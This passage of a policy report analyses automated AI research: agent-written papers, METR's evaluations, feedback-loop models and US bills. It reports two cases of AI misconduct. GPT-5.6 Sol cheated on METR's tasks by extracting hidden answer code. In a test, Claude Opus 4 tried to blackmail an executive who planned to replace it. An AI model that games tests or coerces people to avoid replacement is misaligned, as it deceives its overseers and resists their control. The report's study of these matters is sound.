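2. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented chips for experiments and access to the internet.
3. They asked an author of each original paper to grade the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

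The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People only had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. The agents' first ideas were also good, and both reviewers noted that the ideas resembled their own early approaches.

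The two agents struggled when an idea ran into difficulty. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their more ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. The AI reviewer they could consult never recommended accepting a draft, and they responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

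Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The resulting paper had much the same faults, although this time the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. These weaknesses matter, but a more lenient reviewer would probably still not have accepted a paper that scored a 1 or a 2.

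It is less clear how much the result applies to AI companies. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the companies' progress comes from open-ended research and how much from improving a number that a computer can check. If it comes mostly from improving such numbers, agents could speed up a company's research a great deal and still be unable to write a decent conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

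Twelve collaborators predicted the results before the test. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Even well-informed people can be too optimistic about one part of research and too pessimistic about another.

METR (2026) had reached a compatible judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol in June, though less directly. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes on half of its attempts. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

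The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. It was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its judgment that the model would not enable fully automated AI research mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

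OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. The text gives an informed opinion about one model in June 2026, but it is weak evidence of what a model might do 21 months later.

### Could the feedback loop sustain itself?

Lawmakers who worry about March 2028 mostly fear the recursive self-improvement that might follow. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a process would keep speeding up without additional people or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, this happens if three numbers multiply to more than one.

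- **The return to research** is how fast AI algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is 1.
- **The help from better models** is how much more research a company gets done when its models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nobody has measured this well.
- **The gain from better algorithms** is how many points models gain when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The estimate is 6.5.

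The second number must therefore exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the true productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models had gained 16 points, and researchers at the company reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded, which was too small for the loop to sustain itself.

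Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But they expect each new point to be worth more than the last, so an average over 16 points might not show a recent rise. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself and would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger. The gap between 9% and 15% looks far smaller, but it depends heavily on the fourfold gain. If AI had made researchers only 1.4 times as productive, the low end of what technical workers told METR in a survey, each point would be worth about 2%. The loop would then have to be about seven times stronger, which is within Naam's range. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore be about how much AI helps researchers today.

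Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's other arguments, which concern what happens as research gets harder. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show agents automating only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability should add less speed than the one before, and that further progress will need exponentially more chips and money. In a related economic argument, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last.

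The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research is a lot like mathematics, where AI has gone from unreliable addition to extraordinary results in three years. He argues that in both fields people can check answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice.

Patel is probably right about some AI research, such as making training faster, where results are easy to check. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at the parts of research that are hard to check, such as deciding whether an experiment is convincing or whether to abandon an idea. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think AI may accelerate in narrow, checkable skills before broader ones.

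OpenAI could meet its target even if Naam is right about all of this. An automated AI researcher might do everything a human researcher does and still have to wait for chips to run its experiments. Progress would then continue at roughly its old pace, with fewer people. Evidence against an intelligence explosion is therefore a reason to worry less about March 2028, but only a weak reason to expect OpenAI to miss its target.

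### Is AI already speeding up progress?

Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of an acceleration. That argument has aged badly, at least for Anthropic.

In July, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model was "not close to substituting for" Anthropic's researchers and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to thezvi, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7.

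METR then examined the question at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Its researchers reviewed data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

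METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. METR's central estimate on Anthropic's own index was that the pace had risen to 1.9 times the old one. By a simple calculation, AI would account for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

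This is the most important outside evidence on automated AI research so far, and it has some serious problems.

- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.
- The estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.
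- The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work.
- The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a sensible reason to keep some details from rivals, but a poor one for withholding them from a government that could keep them confidential.

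In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but comparing it with METR's own estimate shows how far employees' impressions can exceed the change in a company's overall pace.

METR's finding is consistent with the two rejected papers. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it makes few contributions on its own. An assistant that handles the engineering can make good researchers much faster, even if it would write a bad paper alone. Anthropic may therefore have doubled its pace without having the kind of automated AI researcher that OpenAI wants by 2028.

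Forecasters still changed their minds quickly. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected an AI able to take over AI research in about 2030 and now expects it in 2027. Thezvi thinks 2027 is less likely than not, but would be surprised not to see something close to such a system by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slow development.

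OpenAI's target looks cautious beside these forecasts. But Lifland and his colleagues named the METR report as their biggest reason for changing their forecasts, so these shouldn't count as independent confirmations of that report. METR also studied only Anthropic, and the March 2028 target is OpenAI's.

### A legislator who gives March 2028 a one-in-five chance

A reader might still doubt that OpenAI will have its automated AI researcher on time. In a hypothetical example, a legislator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that OpenAI will meet its date. She is considering one law that would require companies to report how far they have automated their research, and another that would ban automated AI research.

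Suppose the reporting duty does 1 unit of harm to society whether or not the researcher arrives. If the researcher does arrive, the duty's early warning prevents 20 units of harm. Suppose also that the ban blocks research worth 50 units. The harm the ban would prevent is much harder to guess, so the table gives two possibilities.

| Law | Cost | Harm prevented if the researcher arrives | Expected benefit at one in five | Worth it? |
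|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 1 | 20 | 4 | Yes |
| Ban, if the danger is moderate | 50 | 100 | 20 | No |
| Ban, if the danger is extreme | 50 | 1,000 | 200 | Yes |

The reporting duty is worth imposing if the chance that OpenAI will meet its target is above one in twenty, so the legislator can vote for it even while thinking that OpenAI is probably exaggerating.

The ban is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than 250 units of harm. To judge whether it would, she needs more than her one-in-five estimate. She would need to know how dangerous automated research is, and whether a ban would stop it or just move it to another country. Doubling her estimate to two in five would lower the threshold to 125 units, but the answers in the two rows for the ban would still differ.

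IFP prefers cheap measures for similar reasons, and Sarma and colleagues look for policies that work well whether AI progress is fast or slow.

A reporting duty could also help the legislator decide about the ban. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could share, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. With such figures, she could better estimate how strong the feedback loop is and how much harm a ban might prevent.

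The example assumes that the reports would be useful. If the duty prevented only 4 units of harm, its expected benefit would be 0.8, so it would fail the same test. The benefit could easily be that small if companies chose their own measures and nobody checked them, or if public reports helped rivals go faster. Her one-in-five estimate justifies a reporting duty only if the law specifies what companies must measure, keeps sensitive details confidential and lets someone outside the company verify the answers.

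## Which lawmakers took up automated AI research, and what reasons did they give?

Members of Congress were asking about automated AI research by June 2025, and by December 2026 they had proposed several bills on it, none of which had become law. The sponsors mostly cited things that had already happened, such as the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' growing use of AI in their own research. No sponsor is known to have cited OpenAI's target dates or Anthropic's submission to the White House as a reason for a bill.

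Witnesses made more use of what the companies said they wanted to build. One did so thirteen months before OpenAI named its dates.

### Helen Toner's testimony, September 2024

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023 and helped found CSET, the Georgetown research centre. On 17 September 2024 she testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Richard Blumenthal chaired, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she said that people inside and outside AI companies disagreed most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as smart as a human. Outsiders often took talk of AGI for science fiction or marketing, she said, but inside the companies it was "an entirely serious goal". Many staff thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.

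Toner said she didn't know how long there was to prepare, and she didn't ask the senators to believe the shortest forecasts. She thought it was enough for making policy that companies were putting billions of dollars and thousands of very able people into the goal and seemed to be making progress. This is a sound way to use a company's target because the argument doesn't depend on a date. She added that many of the people pursuing the goal also thought it could be extremely dangerous.

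At the same hearing, former OpenAI employee William Saunders quoted the company's description of its goal, AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). AI research is economically valuable work, so a system that fits this description could probably do it.

Toner asked Congress to make developers of high-stakes systems disclose several things, including risk management, "internal deployments" and safety cases (a developer's written arguments that a system is safe). She did not discuss automated AI research as a separate danger. She also wanted a federal authority to license independent auditors. Companies could show auditors confidential information without publishing it, and lawmakers would no longer have to take the companies' word for what they were doing.

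These were good proposals for overseeing internal use, and she made them a year before California's SB 53 became law. But only two words of the six-page document were about internal use, so a senator could easily have missed them.

### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he repeated the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and wrote that such AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He kept the cautious "could" from Anthropic's submission but used the narrower date from its website.

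He was less cautious when members questioned him. The House Select Committee on the CCP's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records him telling Representative Darin LaHood that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology to arrive" at the end of 2026. He later told Representative Jill Tokuda that Congress should be ready to discuss the effects on society in "3 or 4 years or so". Both could be true if AI arrived in 2026 and took two more years to change society, but a member planning legislation would have struggled to tell which date mattered.

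No committee member repeated the phrase about geniuses or challenged the date. The only other person to use the phrase was a fellow witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who worried that a country of geniuses might invent new kinds of missile.

Clark used the date to argue for a federal framework and for agreed national security tests, ideally within a year. Representative Ro Khanna asked whether an outside body should have to check some high-risk uses. Clark thought it was too early to decide, because the tests had to come first. On his timetable, the tests would be ready in mid-2026 and powerful AI could arrive about six months later. That would leave Congress half the time California took to pass SB 53 and bring it into force.

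Near the end of the hearing, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, brought up automated AI research. He understood that AI systems would "soon have the capability to conduct" their own research and development, sometimes in ways that people couldn't control. He asked how the United States could "best harness" this while keeping Chinese systems from gaining the same ability.

Moran asked about the race with China and did not ask what American companies were doing internally. A lawmaker who sees automated research mainly as a prize in that race will want the United States to get it first and to keep chips away from China. Such a lawmaker has less reason to want limits on American companies, because those limits might help China win.

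In his answer to Moran, Clark said he wanted American intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese systems could do AI research, and he wanted the government to work with American companies to study the risks. Earlier he had described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. He told Moran that you wouldn't want a system like that "to design its own successor". This was a warning about internal use, although Clark didn't call it that.

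Moran also asked what "red line" China must not cross. Beall put it at the point where a system could "build itself and build its successors". Beall said the line applied in California as much as in Beijing, and wanted the government to be testing AI by the time a system reached it. Moran "absolutely" agreed.

Clark's written testimony also included figures on automated research that nobody raised. When Anthropic tested how much models could speed up the training of another AI model, the median speed-up was 8.5% for the latest version of DeepSeek's R1 and 200% for Claude Opus 4. Clark used the figures to show that DeepSeek was behind. They also showed that an American company already had a model that could do a useful piece of AI research.

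### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, 29 days before OpenAI's livestream, so they can't have been responding to the dates that Altman and Pachocki gave there.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan would have to summarise what the tests revealed about dangerous abilities and behaviours, including self-replication, scheming and "automated AI development capabilities". The bill uses the last phrase only once and doesn't define it.

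Kwon and Casper's objection that enforcement begins only at release is correct for the bill's ban on deployment, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving someone access outside the developer's custody. But developers must also take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request, and the penalty for refusing is at least $1 million a day. The bill counts a company as a developer even if it has only taken steps to start a training run, so it could punish a company that had released nothing.

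A company might argue that a model it uses only internally is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the definition requires, but that would be hard to win if the model writes the company's next product. A more serious weakness in the bill is that a company could cooperate fully and keep using a scheming model in its research. The department could test the model and report on it but could not order the company to stop using it.

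The bill's stated reasons are that AI is advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" and that Congress needs evidence from tests before it can regulate well. The text mentions no company, target date or incident. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### From Banks's letter to a monitoring bill

In June 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican senator, sent the Trump administration a letter asking it to consider AI that can improve itself without human intervention. Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that he wanted agencies to take this risk into account in any voluntary testing of the most advanced models. Banks, a supporter of the president, broadly backed an order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had issued that week and saw it as a blueprint for dealing with other dangers. His letter had no legal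 force and did not ask for new rules.

Two broader bills followed in late July. Moran joined Ted Lieu, a Democrat, in proposing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to have ways of shutting it down. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk includes danger from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it covers danger that arises before a model is released.

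The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger developers, according to the summary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue that has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The commerce secretary could restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

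In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, who backed the bill, warned that the "window to get AI policy right is closing", though he didn't say when it would close. His reason sounds like the policy researchers' argument about time.

At the end of August, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It deals with automated AI research more directly than any of the earlier bills. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute that Anthropic had asked the White House to preserve, would have three new tasks:

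- It would track how well AI systems can research and develop later AI models on their own.
- It could ask companies in its testing programme for their internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work goes ahead without human review.
- Its tests of a model before deployment would have to include the model's ability to do AI research autonomously.

The question about human review is well chosen. A person may still check all of the 26% of work that Claude leads at Anthropic, so that figure doesn't show how much work goes unreviewed. Suppose a company told CAISI that the share of its code changes made without human review had risen from 5% in January to 40% in June. The evaluators would learn that people were losing track of the research, even if the model's test scores had barely changed.

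Sponsors gave their fullest account of their reasons for this bill. The press release, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, gives several:

- The largest companies increasingly use their own AI to run experiments and write code, and the public doesn't always see their best systems.
- No federal agency had advance visibility into July's attack on Hugging Face.
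- More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a statement in July asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The release describes the bill as a direct response to this statement.

Whitesides added that when machines train machines, "small glitches can snowball into major security risks fast". All of this concerns what companies were already doing or what their staff feared. The release does not mention March 2028 or the "intern" that OpenAI declared finished about a week later.

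The bill's main weakness is that companies could ignore it. MeriTalk reports that, according to Harrigan's office, the tests would remain voluntary and companies would face no new mandates. A company with something alarming to disclose could withhold it or leave the programme. If "pre-deployment" means before release, as it usually does, the tests might also come only after months of internal use.

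### Two proposals for a ban

In September two groups of lawmakers proposed banning some kinds of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

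The bill would affect internal use in two ways. Companies would have to send the new department their plans before developing a model, so officials would learn about it long before customers did. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans and the ability to modify their own functions.

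The second ban's scope would depend on what "modify its own functions" means. A narrow reading would exclude the ordinary form of recursive self-improvement, in which a research agent trains a separate, better model instead of modifying itself. A broad reading might cover a coding agent that fixes a bug in the software it runs on. The department would probably have to settle the phrase's meaning in its rules.

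Sanders came closer than the other sponsors to citing a company statement as his reason. He told reporters that "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", it would be irresponsible to let them build something more advanced. His argument relied on what the companies' leaders admitted about safety, not on their forecasts of when AI would reach some level of ability. Several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

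Casar kept pressing for legislation after Amodei published his own ideas for it on 30 November. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar replied, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Khanna, who had asked Clark in 2025 about compulsory checks, announced a different ban on 28 September. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes the Human Control Over AI Act, based on a summary Khanna gave CNBC. The act would ban models that recursively self-improve or change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license both the training and the deployment of models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier company and report to the agency, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges.

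The ban's effect would depend on how the bill defines self-improvement, and a lawmaker could reasonably support it under one definition and oppose it under another. If the term covers any AI that helps to build its successor, the ban would stop much of the daily work at OpenAI and Anthropic. If it covers only AI that does so without human involvement, the ban might not stop anything yet, because Anthropic's index shows no area where Claude worked entirely on its own.

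Khanna cited the danger itself, telling CNBC that there was "a civilizational extinction risk". He distinguished the risk of losing control of AI from the risk of people misusing it. He said he had drawn on talks with safety organisations such as METR, not on what AI executives had asked for. As of 29 September he had not introduced the bill.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice.

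A month later, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the most far-reaching proposal on automated research. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Under the draft, CAISI could require a company to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

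With these powers, CAISI might require a person to approve every large training run, or limit how much computing a company uses for research by agents. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft lets the agency set the limits, which partly answers Ball's objection that policymakers don't know enough to write good standards. But it also gives the agency a great deal of power over an industry that is hard to understand from outside.

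Most of the draft would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Even if Congress had passed it on 4 December, the day Hashim and colleagues described it, the main provisions would have started in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for its automated researcher. A sponsor who treated that date as a serious deadline would probably have chosen a shorter delay.

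Senator Adam Schiff proposed a separate bill, the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. By then Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Any that had not passed by early January would lapse with the old Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

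The new majority had not agreed on who should handle the subject. The Center for American Progress wanted a joint select committee with members from both chambers. According to Lau and colleagues, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee.

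Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster because Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in the same elections. In September, Governor Newsom had already ordered California to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland Governor Wes Moore had announced a plan to regulate AI. Europe's Code of Practice already covered automated AI research before OpenAI announced its dates.

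### The sponsors' reasons compared

| Measure | What it would do about internal use or automated research | Status | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal), September 2025 | Federal tests; a report to Congress that covers automated AI development | Went to Senate Commerce Committee | AI's general advance; no company statement or incident |
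| Letter to the administration (Banks), June 2026 | Agencies would consider self-improving AI in voluntary tests | No legal force | The possibility of AI that improves itself without people |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan), July 2026 | Safety duties that take in risks from development and use | Introduced, then revised | A closing "window" for policy, according to Peters |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Whitesides, Harrigan), August 2026 | CAISI tracks automated research and may ask for internal figures | Introduced | Employee letter, July incident, companies' internal use |
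| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders, Casar), September 2026 | Plans due before development; ban on systems that can modify their own functions | Unveiled; no number as of 23 September | Company leaders' admissions about control |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna), September 2026 | Ban on self-improving models until an agency approves; auditors inside companies | Announced; not introduced as of 29 September | Risk of extinction, loss of control and misuse |
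| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy), December 2026 | Tests before internal use; possible limits on pace and automation | Discussion draft | None in Hashim and colleagues' account |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff), December 2026 | Approval before release | Proposed | None in Hashim and colleagues' account |

No company target or forecast appears in the last column. In 2024, Toner had to persuade senators that the companies were serious about their goals. Two years later, Whitesides and Harrigan could describe automated research as something the companies were already doing.

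The table shows only the arguments that sponsors chose to make in public, and lawmakers don't always list everything that influenced them. For example, a staff member who had read about OpenAI's plans might have suggested a bill whose press release didn't mention them.

### The case against legislation

House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump were the most powerful opponents of legislation in 2026. Neither made an argument specifically about automated AI research, but their objections would apply to most of these bills.

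Johnson warned against rushed legislation. He also thought Congress was "obviously less qualified" to understand the technology than the people building it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. On 29 September he said he hoped any safeguards would be voluntary.

Johnson is right that AI companies know far more about their models than Congress does. This is a good objection to letting Congress itself decide how much of a company's research AI may do, but a weak one to the Whitesides–Harrigan bill, because that bill is meant to tell the government what the companies know. Congress also isn't qualified to judge new drugs, so it gives that job to an agency that employs scientists. Most of the bills in the table would do something similar.

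Trump gave several reasons of his own. He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He has often described AI as a race the United States is winning, and he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

On 29 September he told reporters that technology executives "don't want anything to go wrong", because their companies are at stake, and that they would be "policing each other". This point about incentives was his best argument, because companies do have strong reasons to avoid accidents that would ruin them.

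A company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering research that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it would gain by going ahead for any profit above that, even though the expected damage to society is $100 billion. Self-interest therefore protects the public least against the largest accidents, which are the ones that worry Khanna and Sanders. Self-interest also didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid.

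Trump was suspicious when the same executives asked for rules. He wondered when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The executives may believe the danger is real, or they may expect the rules to hurt their rivals more. But if they can judge the dangers well enough to police themselves, it is hard to argue that they are wrong when they say they need outside rules.

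The race with China is a more serious reason for caution. At the 2025 hearing, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken feared that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over what might go wrong, and he suspected that nobody in China was having the same conversation. Toner had told the Senate a year earlier that China was far from ready to overtake the United States and that well-designed rules needn't slow American companies down. Which of them is right matters a lot for Khanna's ban or for limits on the pace of research, but very little for a duty to report, which would take some staff time without interfering with the research.

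The administration has also been more willing to intervene than Trump's remarks suggest. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. By December a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. So the disagreement with Congress is partly about whether to act through laws, which also bind the next president, or through orders and agreements that the current one can change.

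The elections won't settle that disagreement by themselves. Johnson will lose the speakership in January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. With 56 senators, the Democrats will need Republican votes to pass a law on automated AI research, and many more if Trump vetoes it, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

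## What rules did the companies and their employees ask for?

In June 2026, before most of those bills existed, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for binding federal rules on frontier AI. Both companies wanted outsiders to examine powerful models that a developer uses only internally. Neither proposed requiring developers to get permission before using a new model for their own research.

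In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for tools that could slow automated AI research if necessary.

### The reasons the companies gave

Fifteen months after Anthropic sent its forecast to the White House, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the forecast to argue for a bill regulating companies like Anthropic. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a full country of geniuses in the years that Congress can take to act. He thought another year or two of the current trend would probably be enough to reach that point. No sponsor is known to have cited the forecast as a reason for a bill.

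Amodei had held the forecast since 2024, so it doesn't explain why he now wanted stricter laws. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that mainly required disclosure. He had feared that tougher rules, written before anyone knew what the dangers looked like, would create pointless work and miss the real risks. By June 2026, he thought Claude Mythos Preview had proved the danger to cybersecurity. He mentioned Anthropic's data on AI building AI only in a footnote.

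OpenAI's case for rules relied more on automated research. On 9 September, three days after the company said it had its research intern, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He based his argument on what OpenAI said its agents could already do, including some tasks that take skilled researchers several days, and didn't mention the company's March 2028 target.

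### The employees' letter

The employees published their letter on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number later passed 1,300. In the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

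Anthropic leaders Amodei, Clark and Kaplan signed the open letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google DeepMind. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, these were about 10%, 3% and 2% of the companies' employees.

Anthropic supported the letter outright. OpenAI was more guarded, saying the world might at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

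The letter would place no duty on any company, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause. IFP complains that the signatories gave no specific justification for their claims and that "pacing" could mean many things. IFP proposes that if a company's automated research crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage the company to move chips and staff to safety research or to applications of existing AI.

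The letter's vague wording attracted people who disagree about what should happen next. Dean Ball, who opposed safety standards for frontier models in February, had joined OpenAI by July and signed the letter. He didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but he wanted a plan for how to do it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the race to superintelligence, called the letter "softpedaling" and wanted it to mention an option to stop. thezvi liked Soares's wording but thought far fewer people would have signed a letter that used it. The letter is therefore strong evidence that many employees want to prepare for a slowdown, though it gives little reason to think they want one now.

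### Who could stop a dangerous model?

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed most over whether the government should be able to keep a model off the market. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model. The company would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

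*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, examines this blueprint provision by provision. Its author, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that an evaluation of this kind is "mandatory" in name but closer to advisory in practice. The deadline weakens it further, because if six new models arrived when CAISI had staff to evaluate four, two could go on sale without an evaluation. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension in such cases.

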